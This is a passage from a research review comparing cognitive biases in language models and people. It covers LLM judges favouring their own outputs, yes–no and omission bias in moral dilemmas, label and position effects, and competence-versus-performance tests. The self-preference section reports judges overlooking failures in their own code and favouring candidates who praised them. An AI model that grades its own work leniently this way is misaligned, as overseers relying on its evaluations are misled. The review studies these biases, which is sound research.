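The control may remove more than uncertainty. A judge could vote for another model's wrong answer because the judge is uncertain, or because both models have the same misconception. Either way, the vote doesn't depend on who wrote the answer.

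The control may also be confounded because it compares responses with different wrong answers. If the judge's answer is B, it will naturally prefer its own response arguing for B to another model's response arguing for C. Roytburg and colleagues checked this by using only responses with the same wrong answer as the judge's. The results were consistent, though statistically noisier, which makes it harder to attribute the remaining bias to the judge favoring its own mistaken answer.

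### Self-preference in recent models

Pombal and colleagues found this preference in judgments of computer code, where software tests provide an objective standard. They gave each judge a program and a test, and asked whether the program would pass. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to overlook a failure in its own code as in code by unrelated models. These mistakes were uncommon, as 97% of its verdicts were correct. When they compared GPT-5 with one other strong model at a time, using only tests that both had failed, the ratio was between 5 and 12.

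These comparisons control for the difficulty of the tests but not for differences between the bugs. If GPT-5 interpreted a problem incorrectly when it wrote the code, it may well make the same mistake when it checks the code. Programmers have the same difficulty when they proofread their own work, and it isn't usually attributed to vanity. Other judges showed much less bias. On the simple instructions, only two of the 12 judges showed a statistically significant bias, and on medical conversations Llama 4 Maverick judged its own outputs more harshly than those of other models.

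Medical questions also supply the most recent evidence. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight unsigned answers to each question. Ansari and colleagues took the average place that the other seven judges gave an answer and subtracted the place its author gave it:

$$\text{rank bias}=\frac{1}{7}\sum_{k\neq j} r_{kj}-r_{jj}$$

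Here $r_{kj}$ is the rank judge $k$ gives model $j$'s answer, with 1 as first place. Since the judges are all ranking the same answer, a model isn't counted as biased just because it writes well. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other models did, by 1.22 places on average. The table gives approximate ranks for three of them, calculated from their published win rates and average rankings.

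| Model | Place it gave its own answer | Place the other judges gave it | Published rank bias |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.94 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.32 |

Claude Opus 5 almost always ranked itself first, and the other judges mostly ranked it near the top, so its bias could hardly have been larger than 1. The other judges ranked GPT-5.6 Sol lower, which left room for a larger bias, and its bias was larger. Qwen3.8-27B ranked itself near the bottom, but slightly higher than the other judges ranked it.

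Ansari and colleagues have not finished comparing the rankings with doctors' opinions, so nobody yet knows whether GPT-5.6 Sol overrates its own answers or the other seven judges underrate them. The measure shows that a model ranks its own answers higher than other models do. Any judges with different preferences would produce this result if each wrote answers to suit its own preferences.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tried to eliminate writing style as a factor. Ten models each chose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, then scored the selections on a seven-point scale. The selections were distinctive enough that a simple classifier could identify the model behind one 51% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. However, after adjusting for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and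 excluding two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores, Chae and colleagues found an average self-preference of 0.003 points.

The judges showed no detectable preference for their own selections, although they should have favored them if they simply shared the preferences of the models they grade. Any preference may have been too weak to detect, since a list of 20 story elements carries less information than an essay. But the result fits the idea that ordinary self-preference depends on something in the text itself, such as its wording or reasoning mistakes.

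### What happens when the judge knows the author

Chae and colleagues then labelled each selection as the judge's own or another model's, sometimes falsely. Judges scored the same selection 0.43 points higher when the prompt called it "your own selection" than when the prompt attributed it to "another language model". The true author made no detectable difference. Judges also gave research proposals higher overall ratings when the proposals were labelled as their own, although they rated them slightly less feasible.

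Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, found that models also favour their own names. They gave GPT-4o a list of good and bad words and had it write "GPT" or the name of a rival beside each. On ChatGPT's website, 90% or more of its answers paired GPT with the good words and the rival with the bad ones. The preference disappeared when they ran the model through OpenAI's programming interface, without a standing instruction identifying it. It came back when they told the model it was ChatGPT. When they told it that it was Gemini or Claude instead, GPT-4o favoured that model almost every time.

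Models could show the preference even for an invented model called Kingo, so it can't depend only on what the training text contains about GPT or Claude. It also affected practical advice. Across 12 versions of a test in which models rated job candidates and software, they tended to favour candidates who had praised the model they had been told they were, or products that used it. Telling them to be neutral hardly reduced the preference.

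Real names don't always have this effect. When Ansari and colleagues labelled every medical answer with the name of the model that wrote it, the average rank bias fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places. Most of the bias in that experiment therefore came from the answers, not the names. The judges may also not have connected a label such as "gpt-5.6-sol" with themselves, as they would have with the words "your own".

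### Self-preference in people

Psychologists have found many human biases in favour of the self. Michael Ross and Fiore Sicoly (1979) asked married couples how much of various household activities each spouse was responsible for, and the two estimates often added up to more than the whole. Panickssery and colleagues used the same arithmetic on pairs of judges. But spouses also claimed too much responsibility for bad things, such as starting arguments, which is hard to explain as vanity. Ross and Sicoly thought spouses overestimated their share because people remember their own contributions more easily than other people's.

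Memory can't explain self-preference in a model that judges text in a new session. *AwarenessBench* (2026) calls self-recognition in models "amnesic" because a model can only go by patterns in the text, while a person may remember writing it. The overestimation that Ross and Sicoly found is therefore a poor match for the models' bias, even though the totals are similar.

The other human biases match particular parts of the model results more closely:

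- In the endowment effect, people value an object more once they own it. Someone given a mug typically asks more to part with it than others would pay for the same mug. The effect of the words "your own selection" is similar, because only the stated ownership changes.
- In the name-letter effect, people tend to like the letters in their own names more than other people do. The preference that Lehr and colleagues found for a model's own name is similar, but a person's attachment to a name builds up over years, while one line of text can reverse a model's.
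- People tend to like things that are easy to process, such as clear print or familiar phrases. This resembles a judge's preference for text with low perplexity.

Wataoka and colleagues found that perplexity affected models' choices more than people's, but they measured how predictable the text was to the model. The text most predictable to a model may not be the easiest for a particular person to read, so the comparison with ease of processing isn't yet fair. A fairer test would measure how easily each person reads the text, for instance by reading speed, and check how well that predicts their preferences.

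Self-preference in models is thus best classed as having partial human counterparts. No single human bias covers it, and the triggers differ, but it has closer human parallels than option-label bias, for which it is hard to find any.

### Whether the bias needs an idea of self

A model judging unsigned text can prefer its own without any idea of self. Suppose it has learned that good answers begin with a short summary and end with a warning. It will write answers like that and give them high marks, including its own. Lehr and colleagues make a similar point by comparing the model to a person who imitates an admired author and likes their own writing because it has that author's style. A model could also prefer its own text because the text is more predictable to it, or because it repeats the same mistakes when judging, and neither requires an idea of self.

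The strongest evidence that recognition plays a part comes from Pombal and colleagues, who asked nine judges whether they had written each piece of code. When a judge correctly claimed code as its own, it was 1.88 times as likely to overlook a failure as it was in other models' code. The ratio was only 0.72 for code that a judge had written but didn't claim. But the same pattern would appear if judges tended to claim good work as their own, because a judge that mistook its faulty code for correct code would then be more likely to claim it.

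Labels and names work differently, because the model has to connect "your own" or "You are ChatGPT" with the role it is answering in. That requires some representation of a self, at least a thin one. The prompt seems to determine which identity that self has, since GPT-4o took on a rival's name as readily as its own. Lehr and colleagues argue that models have a basic association between "self" and "good", and that this isn't mere role-play, because instructions to be unbiased hardly weakened it. They don't take it as a sign of sentience or a human sense of self.

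Text imitation could account for this association. People write approvingly about themselves and their groups, and a model trained to continue their text would learn that whatever "I" refers to is usually described favorably. Post-training might add to it by giving the assistant a consistently positive description of itself. None of these experiments separates the two sources, but running the name test on base models would be a good start.

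### A matched test with human authors

To find out whether people share the models' blind self-preference, researchers would have to test authors on text they no longer remember. Eight authors could each write short answers to the same 100 questions. Several months later, after an editor had standardised the spelling and layout, each author would rank all eight unsigned answers to every question. The researchers could then calculate rank bias as Ansari and colleagues did.

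After each ranking, participants would say which answer they thought was theirs. Wrong guesses would be the most informative, since they come closest to the case of a judge that doesn't recognise its own text. If some questions had checkable answers, the researchers could also use the control from Roytburg and colleagues, comparing how often participants chose their own forgotten mistakes with how often they chose someone else's.

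The delay also creates a mismatch, because a person's tastes and knowledge change over several months, while a model can return to its text with the same weights. This would tend to make people look less biased than models. Using many short texts and a delay of a few weeks might be a reasonable compromise. Researchers could also have an older version of a model write the text that a newer version judges.

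If people still favoured their own answers when they failed to recognise them, the models' preference for their own unsigned text would have a close human counterpart, probably based on style or repeated mistakes. If people favoured only the answers they recognised, the models' preference would look considerably less human, because human self-preference would depend on knowing which answers are one's own.

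## Question wording that changes moral judgments

A moral judgment should depend on an act and its consequences, so it should stay the same when a question describes the same act in different words. Several widely used chatbots have given moral judgments that change with the wording. They lean towards "no" both when asked whether to do something and when asked whether to refrain from it.

### One dilemma in two wordings

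404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of being on an important call when your roommate has a serious problem. If the question is "Do you leave the meeting to help?", answering "no" means staying on the call. If the question is "Do you stay in the meeting rather than help?", "no" means leaving. A model that answers "no" to both questions gives opposite advice about the same situation, an inconsistency called yes–no bias.

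Yes–no bias is easy to confuse with omission bias, a preference for harm caused by inaction over harm caused by action. To separate them, a tester also needs a version in which helping requires no action, such as one where the meeting hasn't started and you are already sitting with your roommate.

| Situation | Question | A model that always says "no" | A model that always prefers inaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
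| On the call | Do you leave to help? | Stays on the call | Stays on the call |
| On the call | Do you stay on the call rather than help? | Leaves to help | Stays on the call |
| With the roommate | Do you go to the meeting? | Stays to help | Stays to help |
| With the roommate | Do you stay and help rather than go? | Goes to the meeting | Stays to help |

If the tester asks only whether to act, both biases lead to the same choices. They lead to different choices when the tester asks whether to refrain.

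Real biases vary in degree. Suppose a model chooses to leave the call 20% of the time when "yes" means leaving and 60% when "no" means leaving. It leaves 40% of the time on average across the two wordings, which is a mild preference for staying. The 40-point gap between the wordings is its yes–no bias.

### What people and models chose

The main evidence comes from *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025). The researchers asked models either to advise someone or to answer as a person would. Their first study compared the models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) lists the models as GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1.

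Nine of the dilemmas, such as whether to save water in a drought, set self-interest against the good of a group. The models were more altruistic than people on these, but only when the altruistic option required no action. 404 Media reports that people chose the altruistic option about half the time whether or not it required action, while the models chose it about half the time when it did and 99.25% of the time when it didn't. Some of the models' extra altruism may therefore be omission bias.

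The other 13 were moral dilemmas, including whether to allow a medically assisted suicide. The models preferred inaction more strongly than people did, whether or not the action broke a moral rule. Testing both cases is important because, as *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?* explains, saving the most lives in a classic dilemma usually requires acting. In those dilemmas, a respondent who is merely reluctant to act looks like one following a rule against killing.

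In the second study, with 474 participants, Cheung and colleagues reworded the dilemmas to separate the two biases. The omission bias appeared again, and most of the models also leaned towards "no", while people did not. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, names GPT-4o as the exception.

The third study gave everyday problems adapted from Reddit to 491 participants and four models. The gap between the two wordings averaged 4.6 percentage points in people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points in the models, so even the most consistent model had about twice the gap that people did. GPT-4o was one of the four, so rewording did affect its answers on these problems.

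In the fourth study, Cheung and colleagues looked for the source of the biases by comparing three versions of Llama 3.1: the base model, the chatbot, and Centaur, a version fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. Only the chatbot showed strong omission and yes–no biases. They conclude that both biases probably come from post-training for chatbot use. Itzhak and colleagues, by contrast, found that a broader set of biases came mainly from pretraining.

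The evidence about post-training comes from one family of models, and a base model would show neither bias if it answered almost at random. Centaur is a better control because its extra training was on human choices. But its lack of these biases doesn't make it a good model of people. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, argue that language models, including Centaur, cannot replace human participants.

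If post-training is the source of the models' omission bias, the bias has the same direction as the human one but probably a different cause. The human bias is large. In *Omission-Commission Asymmetries in Morality*, Yeung combined 21 samples and found that people judged harmful actions and harmful inactions about 0.8 standard deviations apart. A model that had absorbed this bias from human text should show it before post-training. More likely, post-training rewards cautious advice, and both "no" and "do nothing" usually sound cautious.

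### Whether the pull is towards the word "no"

Survey researchers have long known that people have a bias in the other direction, called acquiescence bias. They tend to agree with whatever a question asserts, an effect of roughly 10%. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested five models for this bias, using questions about legal texts, such as whether a contract clause is valid. Some prompts offered two neutral options, "valid" or "void". Others asked "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" or "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?"

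Braun concludes that in English the models are biased towards "no", whether it means agreeing or disagreeing, and finds no clear pattern in German or Polish. The English counts don't support this conclusion well, because Braun compares the number of "no" answers with the number of "void" answers to the neutral question. That baseline is right for "Do you agree?", where "no" means void, but wrong for "Do you disagree?", where "no" means valid.

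A simpler check is to add up the "yes" answers. A consistent respondent says "yes" to exactly one of the two questions about each clause, so the shares of "yes" should sum to 100%. In Braun's English data, they sum to 98% for GPT-4o and 120% to 130% for the other four models. On this measure, those four lean towards "yes", as people do. All five models also gave the negative verdict, such as "void", more often under both of these wordings than under the neutral one.

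A preference for a word is therefore easy to confuse with a preference for a verdict. Cheung and colleagues found a bias toward answering "no" on moral questions, but it may not extend to other subjects.

### Moral choices that depend on labels

Earlier claims that models share human moral preferences relied partly on the Moral Machine, an experiment in which people choose whom a self-driving car should spare when its brakes fail. Takemoto gave such scenarios to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 in *The moral machine experiment on large language models* (2024). Each prompt described two outcomes, "Case 1" and "Case 2", and asked which was better. Takemoto found that the models and people broadly agreed on preferences such as saving people over pets and saving more lives over fewer.

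Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, reproduced the result for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They then changed the labels in the same 50,000 scenarios from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". With the new labels, the model almost always chose "(B)" or declined to choose, and almost all of its apparent moral preferences reversed.

The original scenarios did not distribute people, pets and other attributes evenly between the cases, so a model that always picked the same label appeared to have moral preferences when it should have appeared to have none. In scenarios that set people against pets, one arrangement of the two was about three times as common as the other, so a model that answered "Case 1" every time would seem to care a great deal about species.

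Oh and Demberg balanced the scenarios and tried 16 versions of the prompt, which differed in labels, order, punctuation and minor wording. The table shows how often four models switched their choice after two of these changes (random choices between two options would switch 50% of the time), and how often they gave the same answer in all 16 versions.

| Model | Changed when letters replaced case numbers | Changed when the scenarios swapped places | Same answer in all 16 versions |
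| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B chat | 53.2% | 51.7% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B | 38.3% | 78.2% | 0.01% |
| Llama-3-8B | 36.4% | 43.1% | 1.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 19.8% | 19.3% | 12.6% |

Mistral's 78% suggests that it chose mostly by the scenarios' position. Oh and Demberg attribute the figure to a label preference, but Mistral changed its choice only 10% of the time when the labels were swapped and the scenarios stayed in place, which fits a position bias better.

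A control showed that the largest model could do the task. When one case killed people and the other killed nobody, Llama-3.1-70B chose correctly 99% of the time with case numbers and 94% with letters, averaged over the prompt versions. The small Llama 2 scored 90% with case numbers but only 51% with letters, so its answers in the letter format are very weak evidence about its moral judgments.

Oh and Demberg conclude that the models can't reason about moral dilemmas, but their data on single attributes support a narrower conclusion. For scenarios that differed in only one respect, they compared the answers to three prompts at a time. Random answers would fail to match 75% of the time. Llama-3.1-70B's answers failed to match 70% of the time when the choice was between men and women, but only 22% for more versus fewer lives and 16% for people versus pets. The model seems to have had fairly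 stable preferences about numbers and species and almost none about sex. Many people would also say that sex shouldn't matter, and their answers would look just as arbitrary if they were forced to choose.

### Separating the judgment from the format

The models in these studies are now old. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) tested ten recent models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families on 20 established moral dilemmas. Varying the reasoning settings produced 23 configurations, which answered 1.35 million prompts.

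Each dilemma has one course of action that breaks a moral rule for the greater good. Let $p_{\text{yes}}$ be the probability that a model chooses it when "yes" stands for it, and $p_{\text{no}}$ the probability when "no" does. Huang calculates

$$z=p_{\text{yes}}+p_{\text{no}}-1,\qquad b=p_{\text{yes}}-p_{\text{no}}$$

The first number estimates the model's moral stance, from −1 to 1, because the pull of the answer word cancels out. The second measures that pull, because the stance cancels out. If the act in question is leaving the call, the hypothetical model that left 20% and 60% of the time has a stance of −0.2 and a pull of −0.4, where the minus sign means the pull is towards "no".

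Putting "no" before "yes" in half the prompts separates the effect of the word from the effect of its position. Without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a pull of −0.91 when "yes" came first, which is close to answering "no" whatever the question. Huang's figures imply a pull of −0.49 when "no" came first. The average of the two, −0.70, is the pull towards the word "no", and half their difference, −0.21, is a pull towards whichever option comes last.

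A model may also tend to affirm whatever the question asks, approving when asked if it approves and opposing when asked if it opposes. Huang calls this verdict attachment and measures it by replacing "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B and varying the labels' meanings and order.

| Model, without reasoning | Pull with "yes" first | Part due to the word | Part due to position | Verdict attachment |
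| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |

The two Claude models showed little tendency to reject. They favoured the word "no" and the end of the list, though some of their answers were unusable, so the exact sizes of these biases are less certain. GPT-5.6 Luna would pass an ordinary yes–no test, yet it had the strongest bias towards a particular verdict of all the models. Such a test can miss a bias towards affirming if a bias towards the word "no" offsets it.

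Every configuration showed at least one detectable bias, and newer models were not consistently better. Reasoning reduced some biases. It moved Sonnet 4.5's overall pull 0.70 closer to zero, and Luna's verdict attachment fell from 0.42 to 0.22 as its reasoning effort rose. But some settings that requested a little reasoning produced almost none. For example, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote no reasoning in 99% of its answers at low effort.

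### No settled view, or a hidden one

These results could mean that a model has no moral view of the dilemma, and its answer depends on whatever happens to be in the prompt. Or it may have a view that the forced choice hides. Formats that don't force a choice between labels could help distinguish these readings, because answers there should also be inconsistent if the model has no view.

Huang tried two such formats. In the first, models rated how acceptable each course of action was, in 24 versions that varied the scale, its direction and the wording. A model's stance was its average rating for one course minus its average for the other. The ratings were fairly steady, with a typical spread of 0.14 between versions on a scale from −1 to 1.

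In the second format, models wrote in their own words what they would do, and other models classified the decisions. Judging models from two families both classified 97.5% of the 23,035 answers as committing to a course of action, and they always identified the same one. Stances from the free text had a median correlation of 0.87 with both those from the ratings and those from the balanced yes–no questions. So in most of these models, something about the dilemma affects the answer in much the same way whichever format is used.

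A correlation across dilemmas still leaves room for inconsistency on a single dilemma. Huang describes how a stable stance and a strong format bias can coexist:

$$p_{\text{yes}}=\sigma\!\left(\frac{\theta+m}{s}\right),\qquad p_{\text{no}}=\sigma\!\left(\frac{\theta-m}{s}\right)$$

Here $\theta$ is the stance from the ratings, $m$ is the pull of the format, $s$ is how gradually choices change with stance, and $\sigma$ is a curve that turns any number into a probability. Suppose a model has $m=-0.2$ and $s=0.1$. On a dilemma where it strongly favours acting, with $\theta=0.8$, it chooses to act more than 99% of the time under both wordings. When it rates the two courses equally, with $\theta=0$, it chooses to act 12% of the time if "yes" means acting and 88% if "no" does. The pull of the format is the same in both dilemmas, but it noticeably changes the model's choices only in the second.

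Both readings can therefore be true of one model on different dilemmas. As with letter preferences, the format matters most when the model is undecided, and in those cases a tester can learn almost nothing about its values from a single forced answer. A model will look much more erratic on a questionnaire of hard dilemmas than on one of easy dilemmas.

This account fits recent models on famous dilemmas better than it fits the small models in the Moral Machine experiment, some of which chose by label even when one case killed nobody. Huang also kept the stories fixed and notes that they may have been in the models' training data. A model that learned a consistent answer to a well-known dilemma could still answer an unfamiliar one inconsistently. A good next test would keep the moral structure and change the people, places and events.

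### How human moral judgments shift

Oh and Demberg assume that small changes to a prompt would not substantially affect people's values, but they did not test this on people. Human moral judgments do change with how a dilemma is presented. In the best-known case, described in *A moral Turing test* (2026), people are less willing to push someone in front of a trolley to save others than to sacrifice one person by less direct means. Two versions of GPT-3.5 showed the same pattern.

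However, pushing a person and diverting a trolley are different acts, and some people would defend judging them differently, whereas nobody would defend a judgment that depends on whether "yes" or "no" stands for leaving a call. A closer human parallel is the effect of reading a dilemma in a foreign language, which changes the description but not the act. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (Barabadi, Fotuhabadi and colleagues, 2026) summarises evidence that people reading in a foreign language make more utilitarian choices, ones that favour the greater good. One proposed explanation is that a foreign language provokes less emotion.

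The foreign-language effect pushes people towards a particular kind of moral choice, whereas a preference for "no" pushes a model towards whichever choice "no" means in the question. The yes–no bias on moral questions is therefore a good candidate for a non-human bias, at least where it comes from the word "no" itself.

Verdict attachment is less clearly unique to models. Agreeing to both "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?" looks much like human acquiescence, which some researchers explain as deference to whoever wrote the questionnaire. Huang warns against reading the models' version as flattery, because the prompts express no opinion that a model could agree with, but neither do many survey questions that people acquiesce to. Huang tested neutral answer labels only on models, so it is unknown how much human acquiescence would remain without the words "yes" and "no".

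## When fair testing removes a human–model difference

Some of the tests described so far treated people and models differently. For example, Tjuatja and colleagues made models answer misspelled survey questions with a single token, whereas a person can slow down and reread. A model that fails such a test may lack the ability being tested, or the test conditions may prevent it from showing that ability.

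Linguists and psychologists separate these possibilities by distinguishing competence from performance, a distinction Noam Chomsky introduced into linguistics in 1965. English speakers occasionally say "I swimmed yesterday" although they know the past tense of "swim", and they lose track of long sentences because their working memory is limited. In both cases their performance falls short of their competence. Someone who can't follow Mandarin because they never learned it lacks the competence. Signature testing needs this distinction because an error is evidence of how a process works only if that process caused it.

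### Lessons from infants and a chimpanzee

Firestone (2020) argued in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that AI researchers should make the same allowances for machines that psychologists make for infants and animals. Babies drop their favourite toys without seeming to expect them to fall. This could be because they know nothing about gravity or because they can't control their hands well. Psychologists therefore used a test that required only looking, in which infants watched puppet shows where an object either rested on a surface or floated in the air. The infants looked longer at the floating object, as if it surprised them. The apparent difference between infants and adults came largely from the infants' clumsiness.

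Chimpanzees raised around people don't learn to speak, but this could be because their vocal tracts can't produce the sounds. To rule this out, researchers placed a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky with a human family and taught him American Sign Language. Nim learned some signs and short phrases but never the grammar that lets signers build complex sentences. Because this difference remained in the fairer test, it is better evidence that chimpanzees lack a human ability than their failure to speak.

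Firestone calls such tests species-fair comparisons. They can also correct overestimates of human ability. Buckner (2019), in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligences*, notes that some researchers tested children on a caregiver's lap and chimpanzees behind Plexiglas with strangers, then credited the children's better results to superior minds. Buckner argues that critics of AI make a similar mistake when they say that a child learns to recognise a toy from one example while a network needs thousands. In ten minutes of play, the child sees the toy from many angles, and the brain may replay the experience during sleep. Buckner estimates that this could amount to tens of thousands of training examples.

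### Three rules and the images that fool machines

Firestone drew three rules for fair comparison from research on image recognition. Much of that research concerned adversarial images, which are altered or constructed to make a network mislabel them. Changing a few pixels can switch a network's label from "daisy" to "jaguar", and a network may label a meaningless pattern of stripes "crossword puzzle" with high confidence. People don't seem to make these mistakes.

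One rule is to give machines the same limits as people. Some image alterations that fool networks are too faint for an ordinary screen to display, so people may be immune only because the alterations never reach their eyes. Elsayed and colleagues searched for alterations that would fool several networks even when the networks saw each image through a simulated human retina. The alterations that worked also affected people. When a picture of a cat was altered until the networks called it a dog, it acquired doglike features, and people who saw it briefly also tended to call it a dog. This shows that people and networks share some sensitivities, but not that the fainter alterations would fool a person with sharper eyes.

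A fair test should also place the same limits on people as on machines. The networks had to choose from a fixed list of labels and could not answer "black and white stripes". Zhou and Firestone gave people the same restriction, showing them the striped pattern with "crossword puzzle" and labels such as "bagel" and "starfish". People agreed with the network's choice more often than chance. Buckner suggests that the network's label describes what an image looks like, and that the network has no way to add that it isn't really a crossword puzzle. People may still have disagreed with the network often, so the restricted choice of labels explains some of the strange answers but not necessarily all.

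The last rule is to fit the task to each system being tested. People can recognise an aeroplane from a small patch of a photograph, but their accuracy collapses below a certain patch size. Networks' accuracy on the same patches declined gradually, which Ullman and colleagues took as a sign of a fundamentally different process. However, they had chosen the patches by testing people. When Funke and colleagues chose patches by testing a network, its accuracy collapsed just as suddenly. The fairer test removed that difference but left a smaller one, because the network still relied on different parts of the image from those people used.

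Firestone also describes a difference that none of the rules removes. Kim and colleagues trained nine networks to judge whether two simple shapes were the same or different, and all nine scored at or near chance. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was no better than chance after a million. Poor eyesight and a restricted list of labels can't explain this failure. Ducklings and pigeons can do similar tasks. Like Nim's failure to learn grammar, the networks' failure probably reflected a real limit, at least of those networks.

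### Deeply nested sentences

The best-known dispute of this kind about language models concerns grammar. In "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are red", the verb "holds" agrees with "man" and "are" agrees with "keys", so a reader has to keep track of two subjects at once.

Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues tested 61 Italian-speaking students on sentences like this in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020). Each student read 540 sentences, shown one word every half second, and reported whether each sentence was acceptable. In a third of the sentences, one verb was singular when it should have been plural, or the reverse. The hardest errors to spot were in the inner verb ("holds" in the example) when other words separated it from its subject and the two subjects differed in number. People did only slightly better than chance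 on these (p = 0.028). An older type of network did worse than chance, because it usually made the inner verb agree with the outer subject.

In *Can Transformers Process Recursive Nested Constructions, Like Humans?*, Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2022) tested eight transformers on similar sentences. They gave each model the sentence up to the verb and checked whether it assigned a higher probability to "holds" or "hold". The English models were almost perfect on "The keys that the man holds". Adding three words after "man", such as "near the cabinet", took them below chance in some cases. For the GPT-2 models, this happened only when a singular inner subject came between two plural nouns, as in "The keys that the man near the cabinets". Lakretz and colleagues concluded that transformers process syntax in a brittle way compared with humans.

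But the students had received instructions, 40 practice sentences at the start of each of two sessions, and feedback after every answer, while the models had received only the beginning of a sentence. The languages also differed, since the successful readers were Italian and the main results for transformers were in English.

Andrew Lampinen repeated the test but gave the models some guidance, putting either two or eight example sentences in the prompt. He used two versions of a model called Chinchilla, with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters, as Lappin (2026) reports in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*. With two examples, the smaller model did at least as well as people, and better on the more complex sentences. The larger one beat people on almost every type of nested sentence. Both models did significantly better with eight examples. Lampinen points out that the two-example prompt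 contained less information than the students' instructions.

Two sentences are unlikely to teach a model English agreement from scratch. They more likely showed it what kind of text to continue, which supports the view that the earlier failure was one of performance. But Chinchilla is also much larger than any GPT-2 model, so size may account for some of the improvement over the 2022 results.

The new comparison is unfair in a different way. The students saw each word for a quarter of a second and couldn't look back, while a transformer has every earlier word available when it predicts the verb. On Chomsky's account, people know the grammar of nested sentences and fail because they run out of memory. A model that beats them may therefore have a better memory and no better grasp of grammar. Letting people reread the sentence would remove the model's memory advantage.

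### Two mistakes about unfamiliar minds

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, use this dispute to illustrate a mistake they call auxiliary oversight, which is to assume that a failed test always means a missing ability. An auxiliary factor is something that lowers performance but isn't part of the ability being tested. They describe three kinds:

- The task may make extra demands. Hu and Frank asked models whether "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" is the better sentence, and separately compared the log-probabilities of the two. The probabilities often revealed a better grasp of grammar than the answers did.
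- The model may have too little computation. An experimental model called Huginn can repeat its internal processing before it answers. It had to complete a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars but needed larger jars because "the ____ were too big". With a few repetitions it preferred "jars", and with more it preferred "glow sticks".
- Another process may interfere. Researchers trained small transformers on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. The networks developed a general method while they still had memorised answers to the training problems, and for a time those memorised answers spoiled their results on new ones.

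The second mistake, which Millière and Rathkopf call mechanistic chauvinism, is to dismiss a model's success because the model didn't reach it as a person would. A model with a general method for adding numbers can add, even if no person uses that method. If the model had only memorised a table of sums, its success wouldn't show that it can add, because it would fail on new numbers.

This is a good rule for deciding whether a model has an ability, but not for deciding whether it shares human cognition, which depends on the method the model uses. Claude adds 36 and 59 along parallel paths, which is a reason to deny that it adds like a pupil who carries the 1, though not that it can add.

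### Analogies in a scrambled alphabet

A dispute over letter puzzles is harder to settle. If "a b c d" changes to "a b c e", how should "i j k l" change? Most people answer "i j k m". In 2023, the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 outscored the average student on most puzzles of this type, and concluded that it had acquired an ability to reason by analogy.

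Critics suspected that GPT-3 was relying on similar puzzles in its training text. In *Response*, Hodel and West (2023) therefore put the puzzles in a made-up alphabet that began "x y l k w b f z t n", which they included in the prompt. In this alphabet "z" follows "f", so moving the last letter of "k w b f" one step forward gives "k w b z".

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran a larger version. They reordered between 2 and 20 letters of the alphabet, and in some puzzles replaced letters with other symbols. They gave 263 people 14 puzzles each and tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On the simplest puzzles, averaged over all the alphabets, people were right 75% of the time, GPT-3 49% and GPT-4 45%. People did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models did much worse as the alphabets became less familiar.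 People also did poorly on puzzles that combined several changes.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that puzzles with a scrambled alphabet test counting as well as analogy, because a model has to work out each letter's position in an unfamiliar list. Language models were known to count badly, so Webb and colleagues let GPT-4 write and run code to look up the positions. With code, it solved 40 of 60 puzzles that moved letters by one step and 30 of 60 that moved them by two, which was statistically indistinguishable from people's results. Without code, it did significantly worse than people. Of its 50 errors with code, 23 followed a different but valid rule, a rate similar to the one Lewis and Mitchell had found in people.

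The errors also support the counting explanation. GPT-4 solved only one of the ten puzzles that extended a sequence by two steps, and that was the only one where it used code to measure the step.

The experiment changed more than the ability to count, though. GPT-4 had to give only the answer when it worked without code, but it usually wrote out a long chain of thought when it could use code. The extra reasoning may have helped even where counting wasn't the problem. Lewis and Mitchell had also found that the models were generally accurate at naming the letter before or after a given one in each made-up alphabet, and a one-step puzzle requires little more counting than that. A better test would print a number beside every letter, for both people and models, and leave everything else unchanged.

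Counting can't explain another of Lewis and Mitchell's results. They used puzzles in which one digit is missing from a three-by-three grid that follows a pattern, such as a row of 2s, a row of 5s and a row of 6s. In the original version, the missing digit was always at the bottom right. They then moved the gap to a random place, or replaced the digits with symbols.

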